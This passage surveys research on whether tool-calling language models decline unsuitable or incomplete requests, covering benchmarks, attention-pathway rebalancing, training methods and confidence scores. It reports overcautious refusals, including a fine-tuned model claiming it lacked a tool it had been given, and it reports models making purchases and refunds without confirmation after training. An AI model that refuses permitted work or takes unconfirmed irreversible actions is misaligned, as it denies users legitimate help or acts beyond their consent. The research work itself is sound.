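In the current version, BFCL V4, the two irrelevance sets make up 10% of the overall score. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives the other weights as 40% for agent tasks such as web search, 30% for conversations with several turns, and 10% each for the two groups of single-turn calls. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) leaves out web search and rescales the other weights, which raises irrelevance to 12.5%, so its totals aren't directly comparable with the official ones. The overall score is a poor measure of whether a model declines when it should, because a model that always declines gets all ten official points for irrelevance, while raising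 a model's irrelevance score from 46% to 91.5% would add less than five points to its total. Some versions of the benchmark don't test declining at all, such as Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, an adaptation for another testing framework that runs only one category, in which the model has to make a call.

BFCL's multi-turn part also contains matched pairs, although the official score does not use them. In 200 of its conversations, a function needed for the user's request is missing for one turn. In another 200, the user leaves out a necessary detail. Under Berkeley's instructions, the model should ask about the gap instead of making a call. But Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring software skips that turn, so a model that guesses does no worse there than one that asks.

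Each of these conversations has a counterpart with nothing missing. Liu and Han checked the pairs and kept 223 in which the turn called for an action that changes something, such as placing an order. They then averaged two rates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(P(\text{acts} \mid \text{nothing missing}) + P(\text{holds back} \mid \text{something missing})\bigr)$$

A model that always acts scores 50%, as does one that never acts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%, the best of seven models, by acting on 83.4% of the complete turns and holding back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. It ranked sixth on the official scoring of the same incomplete conversations. Qwen3.6-27B, which ranked first there, acted on 97.8% of the complete turns but held back on only 56.5% of the incomplete ones.

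Liu and Han also added a line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking. The model's official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 percentage points, with no detectable change in how well it distinguished complete turns from incomplete ones. A developer who tuned a prompt to raise the official score could therefore end up with an assistant that is more likely to act on incomplete turns.

### Tools with the right parameters and the wrong purpose

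Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that many tests of irrelevant tools are too easy because they pair requests and tools at random. A random tool usually has the wrong purpose, but it also needs details the user hasn't given, so a model can reject it for the missing details without considering its purpose. Their dataset, SABEval, prevents this by pairing requests with tools that have the wrong purpose but whose parameters the request can fill. For example, the title and region in the earlier Spider-Man request fit both parameters of the Nintendo tool, although the user wanted a PlayStation game.

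To make many such cases, the researchers took tools from BFCL and another benchmark, ACEBench, and replaced the specific thing each tool handled with a blank. They filled the blank in different ways to produce an average of about nine sibling tools from each template, with the same parameters but different purposes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote requests for each tool, with a value for every parameter in each request. The researchers then paired the requests with a sibling of the right tool. The 101 templates, with ten pairings each and five requests per pairing, gave 5,050 near misses. They also made four harder versions by adding one to four parameters to every template and writing new requests to match.

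They called a perfect match between the details in a request and a tool's parameters *structural alignment*, and the tendency to make a call because of it *structural alignment bias*. This is how often each model called the unsuitable tool:

| Model | Random tool | Sibling tool | Sibling tool, four added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
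| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

BFCL's irrelevance category seems to fall between the two extremes. Qwen3-8B wrongly made a call on 8.5% of the requests in that category, compared with 0.04% for random tools and 34.3% for siblings, though different researchers ran the tests, possibly with different settings. ToolACE and Watt-Tool are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in tool use, but their error rates on sibling tools differ by a factor of four. That training evidently has a large effect, although Liu, Lin and colleagues did not try to find the source of the bias.

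To test whether the matching parameters caused the calls, the researchers edited the tools but kept the requests the same. In the Spider-Man case, they could delete the `region` parameter, replace it with `include_dlc`, which specifies whether to include add-on content, or keep it and add `include_dlc`. Before any edits, Qwen3-14B called 60.4% of the tools in the version with one added parameter. This fell to 50.2% when they added another parameter that the request couldn't fill, 35.3% when they deleted a matching parameter, and 29.9% when they replaced one.

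The tool's purpose stayed the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that the parameters affect the decision. The deletion result is a little ambiguous because deletion both leaves one of the user's details unused and reduces the number of matches. Qwen3-14B called 41.9% of the tools before the researchers added the extra parameter, so most of the drop to 35.3% may come from having one fewer match.

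Another possible explanation for the bias is that models call tools whose text resembles the request. To test this, the researchers moved some of the user's details into the tool's description. In one example, the user wanted men's hiking shoes, and the tool recommended sandals and took gender as a parameter. The researchers deleted that parameter and described the tool as recommending male sandals. Doing this for four parameters raised the average similarity between tools and requests from 0.52 to 0.63, but Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 83% to 57%. Similar wording therefore can't explain the bias on its own.

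### Two competing pathways and a way to rebalance them

Liu, Lin and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model has many *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of the text to another. An attention weight sets how much information passes between two positions. The importance of a weight $\alpha$ is how much the model's preference changes when that weight is set to zero:

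$$I = m(x) - m(x \mid \alpha = 0) \approx \alpha\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the request and tool, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers starting a tool call to starting a refusal, or the reverse. Zeroing the weights one at a time would take too long, so the researchers used the approximation on the right, which covers all the weights with one forward and one backward pass.

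Many weights matter for any decision, so the researchers compared each case with an edited version. When a model had correctly declined a request, they swapped in the right tool, such as one for PlayStation sales, and looked for weights that had contributed to the refusal only when the tool's purpose was wrong. These weights formed a *semantic pathway*, which checks purpose and discourages a call. When a model had wrongly called a tool, they replaced a parameter so that it no longer did, and looked for weights that had mattered only when the parameters matched. These formed a *structural pathway*, which matches the request's details to the tool's parameters and encourages a call. Each pathway had few connections, just 23 in Qwen3-8B.

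When a model made a wrong call, its semantic pathway was weaker and its structural pathway stronger than when it declined. In the Qwen models, much of the structural pathway came from the instructions on how to format a tool call. This may mean that the models attended too much to how to write a call and too little to whether to make one. The other two models did not show this pattern.

The remedy is to multiply the weights in the semantic pathway by 1.1 to 1.5 and those in the structural pathway by 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers chose the multipliers on separate examples, balancing wrong calls against failures to call a suitable tool. They then tested the result on tool templates they had not used to find the pathways. Averaged over the five models and all versions of the dataset, the rate of wrong calls fell from 56.3% to 10.7%. Adding the instruction "If none of the tools can be used, point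 it out" instead lowered the rate only to 45.1%.

On ACEBench tasks that need a tool, rebalancing lowered no model's accuracy by more than four percentage points, so the rebalanced models were not simply declining everything. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SABEval examples cut wrong calls further, to between 1.4% and 4.4% depending on the version, compared with 4.3% to 11.1% for rebalancing. But every request in SABEval is unmatched, so that result alone doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model would still call a suitable tool. Rebalancing requires access to a model's internal workings, so a company can't use it on someone else's closed model.

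In the main experiments, the researchers switched off the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning. They turned it on for a smaller test, using ten templates from the version with one added parameter, and wrong calls fell from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen3-32B called 62.2% of the unsuitable tools in that version, more than any of the smaller Qwen models. All of these are small open models, and each test involved a single tool and a single request, so the rates may be very different for the best models of late 2026.

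### Related functions in tasks with several steps

Functions with compatible inputs can also mislead larger models when a suitable sequence of calls exists. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) generated tasks in which a model had to find the value of a variable by calling functions in the right order, passing the output of one as an input to the next. The functions had made-up names, so a model couldn't have learned them in training. The researchers then added up to 40 irrelevant functions. Some were "connected", meaning they accepted the outputs of the necessary functions, and others had nothing in common with them.

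Connected functions did the most harm in most of the seven models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did better with unconnected functions on the list than with no irrelevant functions. In one failed run, it called two connected functions and replaced a correct value it had already found with the output of one of them. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions, but 15.0% of those that needed twenty.

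Repeating all the values found so far after each call raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% in tests with five necessary functions and up to 40 connected ones. This suggests that some of the failures came from losing track of values rather than from misjudging what a function was for. Every task had a solution, so these results measure wrong actions, not the ability to decline. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may be harder to mislead. A designer testing a newer model could use the same method to make near misses by removing one necessary function and leaving the connected ones in place.

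## Getting the model itself to decline

A developer can have the model that chooses the action also decline requests that match no supported action. The developer can either add "none of these" to the model's choices or, with more work, train the model on requests it should decline.

### "None of the above" in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice exams are a convenient test of the first approach, because a researcher can replace the right answer with "none of the above". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, and tested 28 models. They also made a version of each question in which "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer.

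The models averaged 73.8% on the original questions and 67.4% when "none of the above" was a wrong option. When it was the right option, they averaged 35.0%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek-V3 did best on that version, with 65.7%, down from 90.8% on the originals.

Some of these errors may come from flawed questions. One question is what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. When the right answer, "a fetus", is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out questions like this, but its judgements matched human ones on only 72.4% of a sample of 200. Test designers have the same problem when someone has to decide whether the closest remaining tool is close enough.

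Scores fell least in mathematics and much more in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate an answer first and then see that it isn't listed, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options, and one of them always comes out best. If they are right, an assistant might decline more reliably by writing down what a request needs before it reads the list of tools, though they didn't test that in this experiment.

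The wording of the option also affected scores. When no listed answer was right, GPT-4o mini scored 47.6% with "None of the above" but 37.6% with "Answer not found". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% and 13.4%, respectively.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions about videos. They removed the right answer and compared three ways of asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, chose "none of the above" 33.9% of the time when it was an option. When the prompt instead allowed the model to reply that no option was correct, it did so 43.6% of the time. With neither, it pointed out the problem 2.4% of the time, and none of the ten other models tested on those videos did better. A model therefore needs to be told that it can decline, but even then it often doesn't.

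Most of the open models did worse on questions about timing and the order of events, where the wrong options were more similar to the missing right answer. InternVL3, for example, chose "none of the above" for 11.9% of all questions but only 2.8% of those that required reasoning about time. Showing the models more frames from each video raised their accuracy on the original questions but made them less likely to choose "none of the above" when the right answer was missing. Repeating a frame had almost no effect, so the extra content probably caused the change, not the longer input.

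Asking Qwen3-VL to reason step by step about each option raised its rate of choosing "none of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%. However, its average reply grew from 8 tokens to 1,057, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. Most of the models in this study are small. On a second set of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" 60.6% of the time, about twice as often as the older GPT-4o, so the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

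### Models that return a probability for each choice

A *decision model* takes a request, an instruction and a list of choices, and returns a probability for each choice without writing any text. This makes it faster and cheaper than a model that writes its answer. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of them: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. As with softmax, one choice still gets the highest probability even when none of the choices is right.

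Munot made such lists from three datasets. MetaTool pairs user requests with lists of tools, HotpotQA pairs questions with passages of text, and ECtHR pairs the facts of human-rights cases with ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Some lists contained choices picked at random. Others contained the wrong choices that came with the example, which tend to be much closer to the request. Munot then added "none of the above" to some of the lists:

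| | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mean top probability, no right choice listed* | | | |
| Random tools | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The example's own wrong tools | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| *Chose "none of the above" when offered* | | | |
| Random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| The example's own wrong passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Legal articles, none violated | 37% | 7% | 17% |

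Without the extra option, the top probability was about as high for random tools as for similar ones. With it, all three models rejected nearly all the lists of random tools, so the option is well worth adding. They did far worse on the legal cases. These may be unusually hard, because a case reaches the court only if someone alleges a violation, so its facts will resemble at least one article. To choose "none of the above", the model has to predict that the complaint failed. Munot didn't offer the option with lists of similar tools, so the rejection rate for those could be anywhere between these results.

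GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse a question, returning no probabilities and no reason. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices and about 4% of everything else, so it seems to have some built-in way to detect a list that doesn't fit. Munot changed one refused request in several ways, and the model answered when the list gained a suitable passage or a "none of the above" option, and when a different question suited the existing passages. This test covered only one request, and a model that refuses fewer than half of the lists of random choices isn't a reliable filter. The table leaves out the refused requests. Software using the model has to treat a refusal as a separate outcome, because it has no score to compare with a threshold.

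These models have a reputation for good calibration, but they can still be highly confident on lists with no right choice. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) found that Jev's average calibration error over 33 datasets was 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. On lists with exactly one right choice, Munot found calibration errors of 8 to 14 points for tools and 1 to 3 points for legal articles. Both sets of figures come from tasks where a right answer was available, so they provide no evidence on whether these models can tell that no choice fits.

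A threshold on the top probability would not separate lists that contain the right tool from lists that don't very well. When the right tool was listed, Jev chose it about 79% of the time. Its calibration error was 8 points, so its average confidence on those lists was probably below 0.9, not much above the 0.78 to 0.80 it gave when every tool was wrong.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with known true ones. The errors were what you would expect if Jev worked out a probability for a third answer, "I don't know", and then spread it over the permitted choices. Correcting for this raised the median score for matching the true probabilities from 0.771 to 0.978. If this explanation is right, Jev has the information needed to decline, but its output doesn't show it. The evidence is indirect because TypeSafe doesn't publish how the model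 works.

With ordinary softmax and fixed raw scores, adding "none of the above" reduces the probability of every other option by the same proportion, so the best tool stays the best. But *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that with Jev, every added option changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, and the distortion grew as the list got longer. A developer who adds "none of the above" may therefore also change which tool Jev picks, and should set any threshold afterwards.

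Jev's own confidence score depends on the length of the list too. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula:

$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability and $K$ is the number of choices. A top probability of 0.6 gives a score of 0.20 with two choices and 0.58 with twenty. If the threshold is 0.5, the system declines when there are two choices and acts when there are twenty, so a single threshold is a poor fit for an assistant whose list of tools changes between requests.

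The developer could instead ask a separate yes-or-no question about each tool and decline if every answer is "no". This stops the options from affecting each other, but it lowered Jev's accuracy by about nine percentage points. Munot found calibration errors of 3 to 9 points in the probabilities of "yes", but these figures understate the unreliability, because roughly half to three quarters of the answers had a probability below 0.1, and nearly all of those were about obviously wrong choices. Without those answers, the error was 8 to 18 points.

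On 497 requests that needed two tools, the models gave one right tool a probability 55 to 74 percentage points higher than the other. A system that can combine actions might therefore reject a needed tool because its probability is low. Even five identical copies of one right tool got very different probabilities, and d1 chose the first copy in 98% of its answers.

### Training with preference pairs

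The simplest way to train a model to decline is *supervised fine-tuning*, which shows it requests along with the right responses and makes those responses more likely. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. For example, a user might ask about last Tuesday's weather when the only tool gives forecasts. The preferred response explains that the assistant can't look up past weather, and the rejected one calls the forecast tool. A common method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, minimises this loss:

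$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

$y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly a change counts. At the start, the two ratios are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of explaining and halves the probability of the call, the loss falls to 0.41. The model therefore learns from both the right response and the specific mistake it should avoid.

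Ross and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using When2Call, their test in which a model chooses among four responses. The test questions came from users' requests in the Berkeley leaderboard, and the training set came from another collection of tool-calling examples. Each question had three versions. The first kept the original wording, so the right response was to call the tool. For the second, the language model Mixtral 8x22B rewrote the question without a value the tool required, so the right response was to ask for it.

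For the third version, Mixtral read the tool's description and wrote a question on a related subject that the tool couldn't answer. These questions are closer to the tool's subject than most of those in the Berkeley irrelevance category. The researchers checked 50 of them and found faults such as vague wording in nine, but the tool couldn't have answered any of the 50. Mixtral also wrote all the answer options except the correct calls. A tested model's choice is the option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

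Models without this training seldom responded that they couldn't answer, but they failed in different ways. On the 1,295 questions where they should have done so, Llama 3.1 70B preferred a tool call 1,030 times. Qwen 2.5 72B preferred a call only 478 times, but it responded to another 599 questions with a request for more information, which would not have helped. The Berkeley test would count those 599 responses as successes because the model made no call.

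Ross and colleagues then trained two small models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways. The first was fine-tuning on existing tool-calling data. The second added When2Call examples to that data. The third started with the existing data and followed it with preference training on When2Call, using a relative of DPO that also takes into account how much better the preferred response is. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

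| | Existing data | Fine-tuning with When2Call | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls, Berkeley live set | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevance, Berkeley | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |
| Unanswerable: admitted it, of 1,295 | 218 | 520 | 850 |
| Unanswerable: preferred a call, of 1,295 | 537 | 282 | 106 |
| Missing detail: asked for it, of 1,062 | 288 | 752 | 681 |
| Answerable: preferred a call, of 1,295 | 1,261 | 1,143 | 992 |

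On the Berkeley tests, preference training more than doubled irrelevance accuracy without reducing the share of correct calls, while plain fine-tuning lowered that share by nearly five points. However, the 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct calls fell from 57.9% to 54.0% with preference training, and to 51.7% with plain fine-tuning. The two methods also used different mixtures of examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using pairs. In half of the preference pairs, the preferred response was a correct call and the rejected one was a faulty call, which probably helped the model keep its ability to call tools.

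The last row of the table is less encouraging, because after preference training the model preferred something other than a call on 303 of the 1,295 questions that a tool could answer, up from 34. It chose a needless question on 148 of these and a statement that it could not answer on 138. These counts may overstate the problem, because training changes which phrasings a model favours. The preference-trained model's overall F1 was 52.4 when it chose between responses written by Mixtral, but 66.1 when it wrote its own and a language model judged them.

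If the 303 is accurate, the training could do more harm than good in ordinary use. Only about a third of the When2Call questions are answerable. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 real requests are answerable, and that the other 100 are unanswerable or lack a detail in the same proportions as in the test. At the test's rates, preference training would prevent about 39 wrong calls and withhold about 187 right ones. The training would be worthwhile only if a wrong call were nearly five times as bad as a withheld right one.

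### Why a trained model declines too often

Training can cause excessive declining by making a model decline more readily without making it better at recognising when it should. Tam and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Before training, the model tended to avoid the option, which helped it on the second kind of question by leaving only three real choices. The average of the two scores still rose from 46.3% to 56.2%, so the model learned more than a general preference for "none". Accuracy on the original questions barely changed, so the training hadn't erased its knowledge of the subjects.

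Another possible cause is a misleading pattern in the training examples. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of their own tasks and public tool-calling data. The tuned model made no call on 374 of 400 simple Berkeley requests, all of which the original model had answered with a call. In 255 of these, it said it didn't have access to the tool it had just been given. The public data included hundreds of conversations with stock refusals, and the model had learned to use them for almost any request that involved a calculation. The researchers' own tasks didn't reveal the problem, since the model scored over 99% on them, and its irrelevance score on the Berkeley test rose to 95.8%.

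Removing the refusals mostly restored correct calling, but irrelevance accuracy fell to 75.0%, below the original model's 88.8%. The filter had also removed the examples that taught the model to decline appropriately. For instance, when asked for an external rate of return, the model now called a tool for the internal rate of return.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried two kinds of replacement example. In the first, they deleted the tool a request needed, so that the right response was to name the missing capability. This left irrelevance accuracy unchanged at 75.0%. In the second, they replaced all of a request's tools with one to three others on a similar topic. The original model declined 3,831 of 6,000 such requests, and the researchers trained on 1,500 of those refusals. Irrelevance accuracy rose to 89.6%, and correct calling also improved slightly. Training evidently needs to include near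 misses, since learning to decline when a tool was absent didn't teach the model to reject an unsuitable tool that was present.

Both kinds of example made models behave worse with unfamiliar tools. Across 547 shopping tasks, near-miss training raised the number of purchases, cancellations and refunds made without confirmation from 24 to 64. The researchers suggest that learning a sharper choice between declining and calling led the model to ask for confirmation less often. After training with deleted tools, Falcon3-3B, another small model, made only 0.01 calls per task to the shopping tools, down from 6.2, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

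Preference pairs can also make a model worse at declining. Kovalenko and Redchych built pairs to discourage 18 kinds of mistake, including refusing when a tool was suitable. DPO on these pairs lowered irrelevance accuracy from 77.5% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell to 36.2% when they used only the pairs about refusals and a different training method that directly suppresses the rejected response. None of the pairs ranked a justified refusal above an unsuitable call, so the model learned only to refuse less.

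### Declining as a set of actions

*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds two actions that a model can take when it rejects every tool on its list. With `TalkToUser`, the model asks the user for a missing detail, and with `ChangeTools`, it reports that the current tools don't suit the task and requests others. `ChangeTools` is useful when tool retrieval has missed the right tool.

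Their method, Relign, has two stages. The first is fine-tuning on 10,000 tasks. The researchers left 4,000 as they were, replaced the tools in 3,000 and removed a required detail from the other 3,000. In the second stage, the model attempts the tasks ten times each, and GPT-4o sorts the steps into correct calls, uses of the two new actions, and faulty calls. The researchers turn these into preference pairs using a fixed order:

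$$\text{correct call} \;>\; \text{new action} \;>\; \text{faulty call}$$

The first half of this order discourages declining when the model could have made a correct call, and the second half discourages guessing. The pairs also come from the model's own attempts, so they cover mistakes it makes.

Xu and colleagues tested the trained model on RelyToolBench, which has 348 solvable tasks, the same 348 with unsuitable tools, and 262 with a missing detail. With Llama 3.1 8B, faulty calls fell from 50.8% to 23.4% after fine-tuning alone and to 14.6% after both fine-tuning and DPO. DPO alone reduced them only to 46.1%, perhaps because the model has to learn to use the new actions before it can learn to prefer them. The share of tasks completed without relying on a faulty call rose from 65.3% to 77.2%. The model also improved on the solvable tasks, so it wasn't just declining everything.

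Faulty calls include badly formatted and needlessly repeated ones, so not all of the improvement comes from handling unmatched requests better. GPT-4o labelled the training pairs and also judged the results. It agreed with human assessments 92.7% of the time, but a model trained on its labels could learn to give answers that GPT-4o wrongly accepts.

Xu and colleagues also found that increasing the number of ordinary tool-calling examples from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the success rate but didn't reduce faulty calls. Those examples nearly always end in a successful call, so they don't show the model what to do when no call can succeed.

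### Rewards and stronger models

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of its own attempts, can have the same gap. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a model may learn to call tools by default when its reward depends mainly on success in tasks with tools available, and gives the example of a small Qwen model that used tools even for trivial questions. A training method that penalised unnecessary calls reduced tool use in 7-billion-parameter models by an average of 20% and improved their results by about 10%. Making unnecessary calls is a different fault from calling an unsuitable tool.

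*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their search tool couldn't help them answer. Search-R1 replied "unknown" in under 1% of cases, even when the search tool refused to return results. This is expected, since its training reward gave no credit for that reply, but Anthropic's much stronger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also declined to answer in only 3.2% of cases under the same conditions. An instruction in the prompt worked better on them, raising the rate to 17.3%. The result shows that a stronger model won't necessarily decline when it should, but it doesn't directly measure how often these models call an unsuitable tool, because the agents were deciding whether to answer a question.

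The models that Ross, Tam, Xu, Kovalenko and their colleagues trained to decline have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may keep more of their ability to call tools during such training, but these experiments can't confirm that. A developer who uses a closed model often can't train it or rebalance its attention weights, and so has to rely on the prompt, the "none of these" option and checks outside the model.

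## Choosing a confidence score for a proposed action

A check outside the model needs a confidence score for each call the model proposes. A developer can calculate one from the probabilities of the tokens in the call, from the agreement among repeated attempts, by asking the model whether the call is right, or from the model's internal activations. These methods require different amounts of computation, and a score that detects wrong arguments well may be unreliable when no tool fits the request.

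### What each score measures and costs

A language model writes a call one token at a time and gives each token a probability. For a call of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, three common scores are:

$$\text{product} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \text{mean} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_t \, p_t$$

Researchers usually calculate the product as a sum of logarithms, which ranks calls in the same order. Suppose a call has 20 tokens, of which 18 have a probability of 1, one has 0.9 and one has 0.6. The product is 0.54, the mean 0.97 and the minimum 0.6. Adding 20 more tokens with a probability of 1 would raise the mean to 0.98 and leave the product and minimum unchanged. The mean can therefore hide doubt about one crucial value, such as who receives a payment. However, every slightly uncertain token lowers the product, so long calls tend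 to score worse on it.

Entropy, averaged over the tokens, also takes into account how the model spreads the rest of its probability. All of these scores take little extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. But Ye and colleagues point out that the providers of the strongest models tend not to disclose those probabilities.

Sampling needs only the model's outputs. The developer has the model write the call several times, with some randomness, and checks how often the results agree. *Semantic entropy* puts calls with the same meaning in one group. In its simplest version, it is

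$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. If ten samples all agree, $H$ is 0. If they split seven, two and one, it is 0.80, so a higher value means more uncertainty. The cost grows with the number of samples. On four A100 graphics cards, Ye and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to get one answer per request from eight models, and three hours to get ten.

With *self-questioning*, the developer shows the model the request, the tools and the proposed action, and asks whether the action is right. The score is the probability the model gives to the answer "true". This takes one extra model call per proposed action, or several if the prompt also includes sampled alternatives. In a simpler version, the developer asks the model to state its confidence as a number.

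Finally, the developer can compute a score from the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces from the text so far. If the hidden states of bad calls tend to lie in a particular direction, the developer can measure how far a new call's hidden state lies along it. This takes very little computing, but it requires access to the hidden states, which rules out most closed models.

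### Token probabilities and sampling

Ye and colleagues compared these kinds of score, apart from hidden states, on eight models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They began with 1,000 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard that the listed functions could fulfil. They then added the calls that each model had wrongly made on requests from the irrelevance category. They left out correct refusals, which contain no call to score, and the few calls that software couldn't parse. These are the average AUROCs for telling right calls from wrong ones:

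| Score | Supported requests | Supported and unmatched | Single-call requests and unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Self-questioning | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The product did best in every column, though often by a small margin. Length did no better than chance once the test included unmatched requests, so the product's result there can't be explained by its penalising long calls. The product's AUROC rose when the researchers added the unmatched requests, so it separated calls made in response to them from correct calls more easily than it did calls with other errors. Requests that nearly match a function might be harder, since many of the Berkeley requests are not especially close to the available function.

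The researchers also measured how much accuracy a system would gain by declining its least certain 30% of calls. They used a version of the product that counts only tokens involving a real choice, such as function names and argument values, and ignores punctuation that the format requires. On the two sets with unmatched requests, accuracy rose from about 75% to 85% on one and from about 80% to 90% on the other.

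To get that gain, the system also gives up some correct calls. Out of 1,000 calls at 75% accuracy, 250 are wrong. If the system declines 300 and makes the other 700 at 85% accuracy, 105 are wrong, so it prevents 145 wrong calls and gives up 155 right ones. Declining 300 at random would prevent only 75 wrong calls and give up 225 right ones, so the score is useful. But declining this often is worthwhile only if a wrong call is at least slightly worse than a lost right one.

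Semantic entropy often works well when a model answers questions in ordinary prose, but function calls vary less, which helps explain its result here. The format and the list of functions leave the model few choices. Ye and colleagues found that the average token in a function call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to a set of general-knowledge questions. Ten samples therefore fell into an average of 3.4 groups, compared with 6.4 for the questions.

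In one example, a model looking up the value of a Rodin sculpture added `year=1882`, a parameter that the function doesn't have. Comparing samples didn't reveal the mistake, because every sample contained it and they differed only in details such as quotation marks. But the model had given the token `year` a slightly lower probability than its neighbours, which lowered the product of the token probabilities.

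Semantic entropy improved a little when calls with the same arguments in a different order were treated as identical. Making the samples more random, or taking 30 instead of ten, made it as good as the product on supported requests. With unmatched requests included, it was still 0.02 to 0.07 behind the product and its variant. The only sampling scores Ye and colleagues tested were based on entropy, so other ways of comparing samples might do better.

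### Overconfident and underconfident scores

A developer who calculates a threshold from the harm of each error needs scores that work as probabilities. On the supported requests, Ye and colleagues found that the mean was badly overconfident, because the average token probability was 0.97 but the models got fewer than 90% of the calls right. The product and self-questioning were underconfident, and the minimum came closest to how often the calls were right. Counting only the tokens that involve a choice reduced the product's calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091 and the minimum's from 0.075 to 0.053.

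Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, found the opposite problem with the product. They tested three Llama 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on requests for 50 tools, and the product's calibration error was 0.18 to 0.31. They then scored a right call as +1, a wrong one as −9 and declining as 0, so 0.9 would be the best threshold if the product were an accurate probability. Acting whenever the product exceeded 0.9 scored an average of −0.32, −0.58 and −1.53 per request for the three models. Declining every request would have scored zero, so the product was far too high on many wrong calls.

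Two differences between the studies could explain this. Judging by the published scores, the Llama models got no more than about half of their calls right, so the same product would be more overconfident for them. Subramani and colleagues also left formatting tokens out of the product, which can only raise it. A developer can't assume that a score errs in the same direction for another model or set of tools.

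Recalibration reduced the error to between 0.03 and 0.05, but the average result at high stakes was exactly zero, no better than never acting. The researchers' own method did slightly better. It takes the call that each intermediate layer would have produced, measures how similar each is to the final call, and gives these similarities and the product to a small classifier. The best version averaged +0.01 to +0.02 at high stakes. When a wrong call counted as only −1, it averaged 0.07 to 0.10, compared with at most 0.03 for recalibration alone. Every request needed a tool, so these results don't show how well any of the scores would be calibrated on unmatched requests.

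Recalibration couldn't do more because it usually changes the scores without changing their order, so a system that declines the lowest-scoring 30% of calls will decline the same calls as before.

This kind of correction doesn't work for self-questioning. In tests by Ye and colleagues, calls that scored about 0.2 were right 75% of the time, those at 0.5 were right 63% of the time, and those at 0.8 were right about 90% of the time. No adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can fix this, because the calls at 0.2 were right more often than those at 0.5. Replacing each range of scores with its measured accuracy would fix it, but that reorders the calls and in effect creates a new score.

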